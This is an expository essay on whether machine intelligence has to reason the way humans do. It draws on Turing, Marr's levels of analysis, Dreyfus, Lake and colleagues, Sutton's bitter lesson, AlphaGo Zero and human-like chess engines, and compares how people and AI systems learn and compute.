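# Humanoid and non-humanoid machine minds: must artificial intelligence reason the way humans do?

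## What reasoning like a human could mean

A human-like (or humanoid) machine mind is one whose ways of perceiving, representing and inferring resemble those of people. A non-human-like (non-humanoid) one reaches its results in some other way, even if its output looks human. The terms describe how a system works on a problem, not the shape of a robot's body. In 1950, before the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) had been coined, the mathematician Alan Turing raised the question of whether an intelligent machine has to be human-like, as an objection to his own proposal.

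Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to work out which is which. He saw that the game might be unfair to the machine. A person who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because their arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. Similarly, a machine might fail to pass for a person even if it does something that deserves the name of thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody does build a machine that plays the game well.

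In this reply, Turing treats success in the game as enough and draws no conclusion from failure. He also leaves open how a machine would succeed. He expected a machine programmed for the game to put deliberate mistakes into its sums, so that its accuracy would not give it away. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The right answer is 105721, and a person could make this mistake by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column. But if the witness is a machine, it may have added correctly and then put in the error on purpose, so a human-like answer can come from a method that no human uses.

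### Three levels and one sum

The usual way to specify how machine reasoning resembles human reasoning comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description. The top level describes what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level describes how the device represents its input and output, and the procedure (algorithm) that turns one into the other. The bottom level describes the physical material that carries out the procedure.

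Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which uses addition because it fits what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition without specifying how the register represents numbers or what machinery it uses.

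A schoolchild, a pocket calculator and an abacus user can each multiply 23 by 14. At the top level they are alike, because they all compute the same function, and the right answer for each is 322.

They differ at the middle level. The child writes the numbers in decimal digits and relies on memorised tables. Four threes are twelve, so the child writes 2 and carries 1; four twos are eight, and the carried one makes nine, giving 92. Ten times 23 is 230, and the two rows add up to 322. Pocket calculators mostly work in decimal too, according to Marr, whereas general-purpose computers convert to binary and back. A simple decimal calculator can do without a multiplication table by adding four 23s to get 92, shifting 23 one place to the left to get 230, and adding the two. A computer working in binary can double 23 three times to get 46, 92 and 184, then add these together, since 14 is 2 + 4 +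 8.

An abacus user records a running total with beads, using one rod for each decimal place. One way to multiply 23 by 14 starts with the largest part: 20 × 10 puts 200 on the rods, 20 × 4 brings the total to 280, 3 × 10 to 310 and 3 × 4 to 322. Practised users can do this without the abacus by picturing it. *Abacus in the Brain* (2012), a brain-imaging study of one skilled user, describes this "mental abacus" as a visual imagery strategy that does not rely on language. Experiments by Hatano and colleagues, recounted in *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains* (2022), support this. They gave abacus operators of differing skill a distracting task while the operators held digits in memory. More skilled operators were disrupted less by spoken distractions and more by visual ones. *Neural Processing Mechanism of Mental Calculation Based on Cerebral Oscillatory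 Changes* (2020) suggests, based on the timing of brain activity, that non-experts may calculate one step at a time and experts in parallel.

At the bottom level, the child and the abacus user are alike again, since both have brains and the calculator does not.

The calculator computes the same thing as the child but is made of entirely different material. Their procedures partly match, since both split 14 into a ten and a four and both work in decimal places, but only the child recalls tables. Marr similarly observed that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as a cash register built from wires and transistors. The child and the mental-abacus user have the same kind of brain but do the sum quite differently, arguably more differently than the child and the calculator do. Anyone who calls a procedure human-like should therefore say which humans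 they mean and what schooling those humans had.

A right answer reveals little about the algorithm, Marr's middle level, but mistakes can reveal more because, as he noted, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. When multiplying 23 by 14, a child who forgets the carry in 4 × 23 gets 82 for that row and 312 for the whole. An abacus user who sets the final 12 one rod too far to the left gets 430. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio applied this kind of evidence to their own algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. Their second algorithm computed the same thing but fitted people better.

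"Human-like", as defined at the start of this section, is mostly a claim about the middle level. Agreement at the top level is easy to achieve, since any working calculator has it. Every electronic computer differs from humans at the bottom level, but how much this matters is disputed. Functionalists, for example, hold that something is a mind because of what its states do, not what they consist of.

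### Reproducing thought or solving the problem

The founders of AI left open whether machines should copy human thought or just get results. A 2024 National Academy of Sciences memoir of the computer scientist John McCarthy quotes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name. The proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, once someone had described it precisely enough. But it defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and it didn't specify how the machine should do this.

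Two research programmes grew out of that ambiguity. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that reproduced human thinking. Their General Problem Solver, from around 1960, compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. To test whether the program reasoned as people do, they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people who thought aloud while working on the same problems. By that standard, a correct solution counts against the program if its steps come in an order no person would follow. Researchers in the other programme wanted machines that could solve problems by any method. McCarthy (2007) still held this view in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, where he wrote that AI is related to the study of human intelligence but does not have to keep to methods that are "biologically observable".

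Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook, make a slightly different distinction, between thinking humanly and thinking rationally. Thinking humanly means going through the processes that people go through, and only evidence about people (from introspection, experiments or brain imaging) can show whether a program does it. Thinking rationally means drawing the inferences that logic or probability theory licenses, whether or not people draw them in practice. The two differ wherever people make mistakes, so a faithful model of the schoolchild must sometimes answer 312, which a rational calculator should never do. Russell and Norvig pair these with acting humanly, which Turing's game tests, and acting rationally, which means doing whatever best achieves the goal. They say that acting rationally has dominated the field for most of its history.

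Early researchers often blurred the distinction. Some argued that a program that did a task well must be a good model of how people do it. Marr complained that the field had made a similar mistake for far too long by treating a program that performed a task as a theory of the task.

Arguments about today's systems also tend to confuse three questions: whether an intelligent machine must think as people do, whether present machines do, and whether they should.

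The question of whether machines must reason like humans covers every machine that anyone could build. Turing likewise asked about "imaginable computers", not the ones available in 1950. One generally intelligent machine with thoroughly foreign methods would show that the answer is no, while any number of human-like ones would leave the question open. Whether machines do reason like humans has to be tested by experiment on particular systems, and the answer may change from task to task and with the next model. Whether they should depends on what the machine is for. An accountant wants the correct answer, 322, and doesn't care how a ten-year-old would get it. But a tutoring program that has to find a ten-year-old's mistake should contain something like the child's procedure. It is consistent to believe that machines need not think like us, that current ones partly do because they learned from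 human writing, and that developers ought to keep it that way. Evidence for the second claim gives very little support to the other two.

### How a large language model comes about

Most of the present argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's AI assistants. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is an adjustable number. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next word or piece of a word across a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as involving billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months of computing. In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant or a problem solver by training it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning,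 which is training by reward. Some rewards are based on which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, the reward can be much simpler. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* describes a scheme at the Chinese company DeepSeek that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that such a reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning the model writes before it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that habits such as checking one's own work and switching strategy emerged under this kind of training, without people supplying labelled examples of reasoning. *JudgeRLVR*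 (2026) adds that it lets models explore strategies beyond the demonstrations they have seen. Pre-training therefore fits the network to what people write, but a reward for correct answers gives no extra credit for reaching them in a human way.

A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a network that stands for an input such as a word or a picture. Marr defined the term more generally as a formal system for making certain information explicit, and the choice of system affects which information is easy to see. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Training, rather than an engineer, determines the representations in a neural network. In a network that processes images, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones to combine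 them into faces. A chain of thought, by contrast, is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube", while a model with one tried pencils and candles before settling on coffee beans. Asked for 23 × 14, a model may well write that 23 × 10 is 230, that 23 × 4 is 92 and that the total is 322, just as the schoolchild would, but the computation inside the network may or may not have followed those steps.

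Marr's levels apply to these systems, though imperfectly. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put the training objective at the top, which is chiefly to predict the next piece of text. People wrote that objective and understand it well. The middle level consists of representations and procedures that nobody programmed. Researchers have to infer them from errors and similarity judgments, much as psychologists do with human subjects. Turing had wanted to allow for machines like this, which work although their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how. The bottom level consists of the artificial neurons. Ku and colleagues concede that the middle and bottom levels are hard to separate in neural networks, so an explanation of how a network works may have to draw on both. The bottom level may also be too coarse. *From cacophony to hierarchy*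 (2026), a framework for judging whether AI systems are conscious, divides it into a system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism and the organism's coupling to its surroundings. This division matters to anyone who thinks that a mind needs a body.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a description in terms of symbols and rules can be useful at the top level even when the procedure at the middle level does not manipulate symbols. In the running example, a network might give answers that follow the rules of arithmetic without containing anything like the child's rule for carrying. The same could be true of parts of human thinking, in which case it would be wrong to compare the machine with the textbook picture of a person following explicit steps.

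### The four views

Four views dominate the argument. The first is that general intelligence requires human ways of thinking, so a machine without them will fall short of it however well it does on particular tasks. The second is that human thinking is only one way to achieve intelligence, and engineers can build intelligence that works differently. The third is that language models, having learned from human writing, imitate human characters, and that "the Assistant" users talk to is one of these characters. The fourth, a philosophical claim, is that something too unlike our minds would not be a mind, because nobody could have grounds for calling what went on in it thought.

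## The view that general intelligence needs human ways of thinking

Arguments that general intelligence requires human ways of thinking usually start from something that people do easily and machines have done badly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus started from the everyday ability to sense which of countless facts matter at a particular moment. He traced this ability to the human body and concluded that no machine would act intelligently in our world without something close to one. The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman focused on how quickly children learn, which they attributed to a few mental abilities that appear early in life. They made the more cautious claim that machines would learn faster and more flexibly if they had these abilities.

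### Knowing what matters

Dreyfus taught at MIT in the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky and others in its AI laboratory were trying to build intelligence out of symbols and rules. Minsky wanted to do this "without any prejudice toward making the system simple, biological, or humanoid", as quoted in The New York Review of Books' review of Dreyfus's book. Minsky thought that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a program common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled that he had always thought the real problem was how the program would identify the relevant facts, not how it would store them.

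Dreyfus gave the example of a bet on a horse race. A gambler can usually consider just the horse's age, its past races, its jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just fought with the owner, and either could decide the race. A person who learns such a fact can see that it matters, but a rule-based program needs a rule for it, and nobody can write all the rules because anything may turn out to be relevant to anything else. Minsky proposed "frames", stored descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that include the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that the program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a birthday party, another to recognise when to use that one, and so on without end.

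Hubert Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because they rely on skill instead of looking up facts. A teacher opens the window when the classroom gets too warm, ignores the chalk dust in the corners and attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. Experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher, so what matters stands out. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, an engineer, applied the same idea to commonsense physics. Attempts to write commonsense physics down as rules had produced formulas too complex to be in any child's mind. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn a great many typical cases and how to respond to them, without an underlying theory.

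So far the argument is only against rules, and neural networks also learn from cases. The brothers therefore added a second argument, about generalisation, which means applying what one has learned to new cases. A network should treat a new input as it treated earlier inputs of the same type, but inputs can be grouped into types in more than one way. Similarly, intelligence-test questions that ask how a sequence continues have several possible answers, and most people happen to agree on which is reasonable. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say that it failed to generalise or that it was following a different definition of the type all along. A designer can rule out unwanted generalisations in advance, but then the common sense is the designer's and covers only the situations the designer thought of. The brothers concluded that a network must share our "needs, desires, and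 emotions" and have a humanlike body, including its vulnerability to injury, if it is to share our sense of what is appropriate. Dreyfus still held this view in 2007 and thought that nobody had any chance of building such a thing.

Large language models pose a problem for this argument. They have no bodies and can't be hurt, yet they readily explain why a horse's allergy might affect a race. One likely reason is that people with bodies wrote their training text, and so recorded what people find relevant. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which updates Dreyfus's critique, accepts that transformers, the kind of network behind most LLMs, appear to have solved the mechanical problem he identified. It objects that they calculate relevance as closeness between lists of numbers and do not care about anything. Even if this is true, it would not support Dreyfus's prediction that machines without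 our concerns would fail to act sensibly, unless the lack of caring limited what they can do.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a weaker claim about bodies. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was agnostic on whether intelligence requires a body but that having one certainly makes learning more efficient.

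### The ingredients of human learning

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) also focuses mainly on efficiency. It contrasts pattern recognition, which finds features that predict the right answer, with model building, which works out what causes what and uses that model to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. The paper argues that human learning is mostly model building and depends on several ingredients, but takes no position on whether these are inborn or learned.

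One ingredient is intuitive physics. By two months of age, infants expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. Adults seem to run something like the physics simulator in a video game. They can judge whether a tower of wooden blocks will fall, and what would happen if some of the blocks were glued together or the red ones were much heavier. A neural network called PhysNet matched people at judging photographs of real towers and beat them on computer-generated ones. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgment, for towers of two to four blocks.

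Another is intuitive psychology. Suppose one character is walking towards a box and a second steps in the way. Even infants tend to see the second as hindering the first. But if the box holds something dangerous that the first character doesn't know about, the second is helping. A system that relied on visual cues would need a new exception for each variation like this, whereas an observer who reasons about goals and beliefs can handle them all the same way.

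The remaining ingredients concern how people learn new concepts. People build causal models, combine familiar parts into new ideas (compositionality), and use what they learn on one task to learn the next one faster (learning to learn). Lake and colleagues had tested these together on handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. Their program represented a character as a series of pen strokes, roughly as someone would write it, and reused strokes from characters it already knew. After practice on five alphabets, or about 150 characters, it could learn a new character from one example as well as people could. After the same practice, the best conventional networks got 23% wrong, compared with 4% for people. Even after practice on 30 alphabets, their error rate was two to three times that of people. Because the program did better than the networks with the same practice material, this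 is good evidence that the ingredients reduce the data needed for learning.

### Two hours of Frostbite

The best-known comparison in the paper concerns *Frostbite*, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned such games from only the screen's pixels and the score. A professional gamer practised each game for about two hours. DQN played for 924 hours, or about 38 days, but scored less than 10% as much as the professional at *Frostbite*. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but one of them scored only about 46% after 231 hours and almost nothing after two. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and scored about as well as the professional, or better, within 20 minutes of practice.

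Lake and colleagues thought flexibility mattered as much as speed. Someone who has learned *Frostbite* can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a little, or die as quickly as possible. DQN would have needed retraining for each of these goals, and even a change in the colour of the objects would have ruined its play.

One objection is that the person had a head start. People who play *Frostbite* already know about ice, birds, falling and video games, while DQN began with nothing. A reviewer suggested that the two were solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point: people never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like them shouldn't either. Rachit Dubey and colleagues at Berkeley later tested how much the head start matters by giving people games in which their background knowledge was no help. According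 to Slashdot's *Why Humans Learn Faster Than AI*, the people struggled, while the machines learned as slowly as before. So a good part of the human advantage comes from knowing things that are true of most games, and it shrinks in a game where they are false.

In 2021 a system called EfficientZero beat the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, rather than 924, although it remained far below the benchmark on *Frostbite*. It learned a model of each game and planned with it, which supports what Lake and colleagues said about model building. But it had no start-up knowledge of objects or agents, so matching a professional's practice time on many games did not require their whole list of ingredients.

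### A child's words and a machine's

The gap in language learning is much larger. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is more than 100,000 times as much. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently children learn, since it counts only words. Children also look, touch and move around while people talk to them, and evolution had shaped their brains before they heard anything.

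Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. In the first round, some entries outperformed leading large models on tests of grammar, language understanding and linguistic generalisation. The best results came mostly from better engineering and more passes through the data. Imitating childhood, for example by putting easy material first, worked less well. However, The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, by a researcher who took part in 2024, reports that some inspiration from the way people acquire language can improve learning. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner of the smaller track's ranking for language tasks. That model learned by filling in hidden words, with the hiding adapted as training went on, which is not how children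 learn to talk. The challenge also puts no limit on computation, so entrants can make up for the small amount of text with more processing.

Models do less well when they learn from words that a real child heard. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from the lives of individual children between 6 and 36 months old. As the data grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models that learned from artificial text. Results also varied greatly from one child's data to another's. The speech around a toddler may be enough to teach a fair amount of grammar, while the child learns much about the world in other ways. This fits the argument from embodiment, though richer text seems to partly make up for the lack of a body.

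Two news reports from November 2026 describe attempts to teach networks language from sound. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, reports on a network that learned from recordings of a thousand days in infants' surroundings and whose vocabulary grew about as fast as real children's. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, describes a network that went through two years of childlike experience without learning a word until its makers let it "sleep", that is, go back over its past. Going over old experience may well be part of what makes children efficient, but DQN did it too, replaying each frame of its games about eight times.

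### Reasoning or its appearance

Some sceptics go beyond the charge of inefficiency and hold that LLMs only appear to reason. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) concentrate on abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. LLMs often produce such explanations, but Floridi and colleagues argue that the models are only continuing text in a probable way, and that the result looks like abduction because the people who wrote the training text were reasoning. On this account, a model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because his name is the likeliest continuation, and telling it to think step by step helps because worked steps tend to come with correct solutions in human writing. Floridi and colleagues also hold that a model can suggest explanations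 but can't check them against reality, and that connecting it to another system that does the checking "only proves the point".

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys similar positions. Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" to warn against inferring understanding from fluency. Yildirim and Paul grant that LLMs have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without a human grasp of concepts.

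The weak point in this argument is that it infers what happens inside a model from how the model produces text. "It predicts the next word" describes the model's task, the top of Marr's three levels, but not the procedure the model uses. One way to predict the next line of a proof is to work out what follows from the previous lines. Finding out whether a network does this requires experiments on its internal workings, because calling it "stochastic" doesn't settle the question. Post-training weakens the argument further, because a model rewarded for correct answers is no longer learning only which continuation is most common.

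Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues from test results instead. In "The students enrolled in the program submit a final project", the verb has to agree with "students", although "program" is closer. Adding three words to some nested sentences of this kind made older models perform below chance. But when the researcher Andrew Lampinen first gave a model of modest size two example sentences, it did at least as well as people, and a larger model beat them on almost all the structures. People lose track of long sentences because their memory is limited, whereas the model has the whole sentence available. Models do less well at judging whether one statement follows from another. They score highly on items like those they trained on, but their scores fall quickly on others. Lappin takes this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition and not of deeper reasoning. His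 findings on reasoning support the sceptics, but his findings on grammar count against the idea that a machine needs human methods, since the models matched or beat people by a different method.

### Necessary or only economical?

Most of this evidence shows that human ways of learning are efficient. Lake and colleagues didn't claim much more, and called building AI without human inspiration "perfectly reasonable". In their own example, a network with no apparent grasp of igloos or birds eventually reached 96% of the professional's score, though it took far longer.

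Still, efficient learning can become a necessity. General intelligence includes coping with situations that nobody has prepared for, and many of these come only once. A system that needed 900 hours of practice for each new situation would never be general, however well it did in the end. This seems to be the best argument for the view. It shows that a general intelligence must be able to learn some things quickly, but not that it must do so in the human way. LLMs do most of their learning in advance, during pre-training, and can then take on many new tasks from an instruction or a couple of examples, as Lampinen's model did.

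Lake and colleagues had considered this possibility and compared an immense pre-training phase to human evolution. But they suspected that gradually adjusting a fixed network might never produce the right representations, however much data it had. Their suspicion looks too pessimistic as a forecast of what such training could achieve. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programs trained without human examples had mastered board games years earlier.

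Defenders can answer that mathematics is a poor test of their view, because it has exact rules and answers that a computer can check, and machines were good at it from the start. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus recall, Newell and Simon had a program proving theorems in logic by 1956, and Simon soon announced that machines would handle the whole range of problems that the human mind does. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The defenders' reply is fair for proofs but less convincing for software, where a day's work usually means interpreting a vague request and finding the few relevant files among thousands. That is close to the problem that Dreyfus thought machines without bodies could not solve.

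Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors, makes a different reply in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*. He says today's AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", while people are intelligent at simple things from the start. He finds it odd that systems can beat biologists at predicting how proteins fold without knowing what a protein is. Mitchell likewise told Riley in March 2026 that LLMs still lack the models of the world that a mind needs to deal with novelty. Both describe real differences from people, but such a difference limits a machine's general intelligence only if it keeps the machine from doing something.

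The most accommodating reply is that successful models do contain the human ingredients, because they absorbed causal models and an intuitive psychology from human writing. This is consistent with the account of Lake and colleagues, who allowed that the ingredients could be learned, but it makes the view hard to test. If defenders take every success as evidence that a machine has the ingredients and every failure as evidence that it lacks them, no result could count against the claim that they are necessary. To avoid this, defenders need evidence about a network's representations that doesn't depend on how well the network performs.

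## The view that intelligence can be built on other lines

Defenders of this view rely partly on arguments about what is possible and partly on successes at narrower tasks, because people still dispute whether any existing machine is generally intelligent. Their clearest evidence comes from chess and Go, where researchers have measured both how well programs play and how closely their moves resemble those of people.

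### The space of possible minds

The best-known image for this view is the space of possible minds, which the philosopher Aaron Sloman described in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). According to Shanahan's *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), this space includes the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence that engineers might build. Human minds would occupy a small part of it.

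Sloman later added a second space, made up of "niches", which are sets of requirements that a design may have to meet. A design that suits one niche may do badly in another, and comparing two designs usually means weighing trade-offs on several dimensions. Since very different animals succeed in very different ways, Sloman expected no single "right" architecture for a mind.

The space of possible minds could be vast even if every design that fits one very demanding niche, general intelligence in our world, resembles us. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many. But there are also infinitely many programs that multiply 23 by 14, and most of them differ only trivially. Lake and colleagues could accept everything Sloman wrote and still hold that few designs fit this niche. Ball (2026), in a talk also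 called *The Space of Possible Minds*, argues that we should stop using the human mind as the standard for all others, partly because the habit leads people to anthropomorphise AI. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't establish how varied the designs for general intelligence are.

### Aircraft and birds

The usual argument that intelligence can be built in different ways compares AI with flight. The computer scientist Kenneth Ford (2019) points out that early inventors tried to copy the details of birds, while the Wright brothers studied lift, stability and how to turn in the air. He thinks Turing's imitation game misdirected AI just as a concern with feathers and flapping misdirected early work on flight. Hayes and Ford had already argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that passing the test was not a sensible goal for the field.

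The comparison with flight does refute one argument, that all general intelligence must work as ours does because human intelligence is the only kind we know well. Until 1903, the only heavier-than-air things that could make long, controlled flights under their own power were animals that flapped their wings, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that such flight required flapping.

The comparison with flight also assumes that we can recognise success without looking at the method. This is easy with an aeroplane, because we can see whether it stays up. But an airliner can't land on a branch, and if "flight" had meant everything birds do in the air, engineers would still not have achieved it. Dreyfus would have said much the same about a machine that proves theorems but can't run a classroom.

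The other assumption is that intelligence has general principles, as flight has aerodynamics, which applies to any wing. Marr favored this idea and wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Logic and probability theory provide some principles for any reasoner, but no theory lets an engineer calculate how intelligent a design will be, as one can calculate a wing's lift. Without such a theory, it is hard to know which features of human thinking any intelligence would need and which are particular to humans. Lake and colleagues would presumably put causal models and compositionality in the first group. The Wright brothers did base one of their aircraft's controls on birds, after Wilbur noticed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings.

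### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, replaces the analogy with a historical argument. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and his essay draws four observations from 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
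3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more and more computation to search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over slightly more time than a typical project lasts, far more of it becomes available, and general methods can use it. Researchers tend to plan as though the amount were fixed, in which case human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. Sutton concludes that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run.

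Besides chess and Go, he cites speech and vision. In a speech recognition contest that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation. Early vision programs searched for edges and simple solid shapes, both of which had a place in Marr's theory. Modern networks learn which features to detect and do much better.

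Sutton argues from past cases, so his argument is only as good as its extension to new ones. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to continue. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still supplying much of the ingenuity, for example by designing image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton does make an exception in his essay for convolution, the technique Brooks had in mind, and for a few similar assumptions in modern vision networks.

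The lesson is also about what engineers should put into a machine, and it leaves open what will develop inside. Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can", and such agents might well discover concepts that people also use. His phrase "how we think we think" also allows that researchers may have been wrong about their own minds, in which case the programs that failed weren't very human-like.

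### Search and self-play

Chess was the first of Sutton's examples to become famous. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those and so on. A program of this kind scores the positions at the end of the search, then works back to the move that does best against good play. Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, whereas a grandmaster considers a few promising lines. Sutton recalls that many computer-chess researchers were dismayed and complained that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played. They were right that people don't play this way, and that difference makes the match evidence that intelligence can be built on other lines. However, Deep Blue did contain human knowledge, since chess experts had helped to tune the formula that scored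 its positions.

Go has many more possible moves than chess, and its positions are harder to score by formula. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. One network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only from games against itself. For each position its network produced a set of move probabilities, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, then produced better move probabilities, π. When the game ended, the program recorded the result, z, as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network to reduce

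(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty that discourages very large connection strengths. The first term shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the result, and the second as the network's preferences get closer to those of the search. The improved network then guided the next round of searches. Nothing in the formula refers to what a person would play.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the result can't be credited solely to learning without human games. AlphaGo Master offers a fairer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's design and learning method but began with human games and used some hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it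 89–11.

For the other comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. In professional games, it predicted the player's move 54.3% of the time. The self-taught network was right 49.0% of the time after three days of training, and the larger one 51.3% after 40. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting training. It also seems to have judged professional games better, since Silver and colleagues report a lower error for its predictions of who would win (0.177 against 0.207).

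These figures also show considerable overlap. A network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, in a game that often offers hundreds of legal moves. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, though it came to prefer new variations. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do, but it learned "ladders", long zigzag chases that people are taught in their first lessons, only much later. Good play apparently requires humans and machines to make some of the same discoveries, but they can make them in a different order and develop differently afterwards.

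### Playing like a person

Commentators thought that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor program for chess and other games, played in a more human style than older engines. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested such impressions with games from Lichess, a free chess site. They sorted the games into nine groups by player rating, from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average is about 1500), with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out openings, which players often memorise, and rushed moves, then counted how often each program chose the move the person had played.

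Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, matched 33–41% of human players' moves. Its strongest version gave the best predictions for players at almost every level, so limiting how many moves ahead it looks, the usual way to make it a fairer opponent, did not make it resemble a weak player. Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, matched up to 46%, and each version did about equally well whatever the players' level. One matched 40% of moves by players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. Both engines can lose as often as a person of a given level while playing differently from that person.

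McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia from the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but trained it to predict the moves people had played. They trained a separate version for each rating group, on 12 million games each. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman chess in that many games of self-play. Maia's versions matched between 46% and 53% of human moves, and each did best on players near the level it was trained on. They were also better than Leela at predicting people's serious mistakes. No version could get close to 100% at every level, because players of different strengths choose different moves in the same position.

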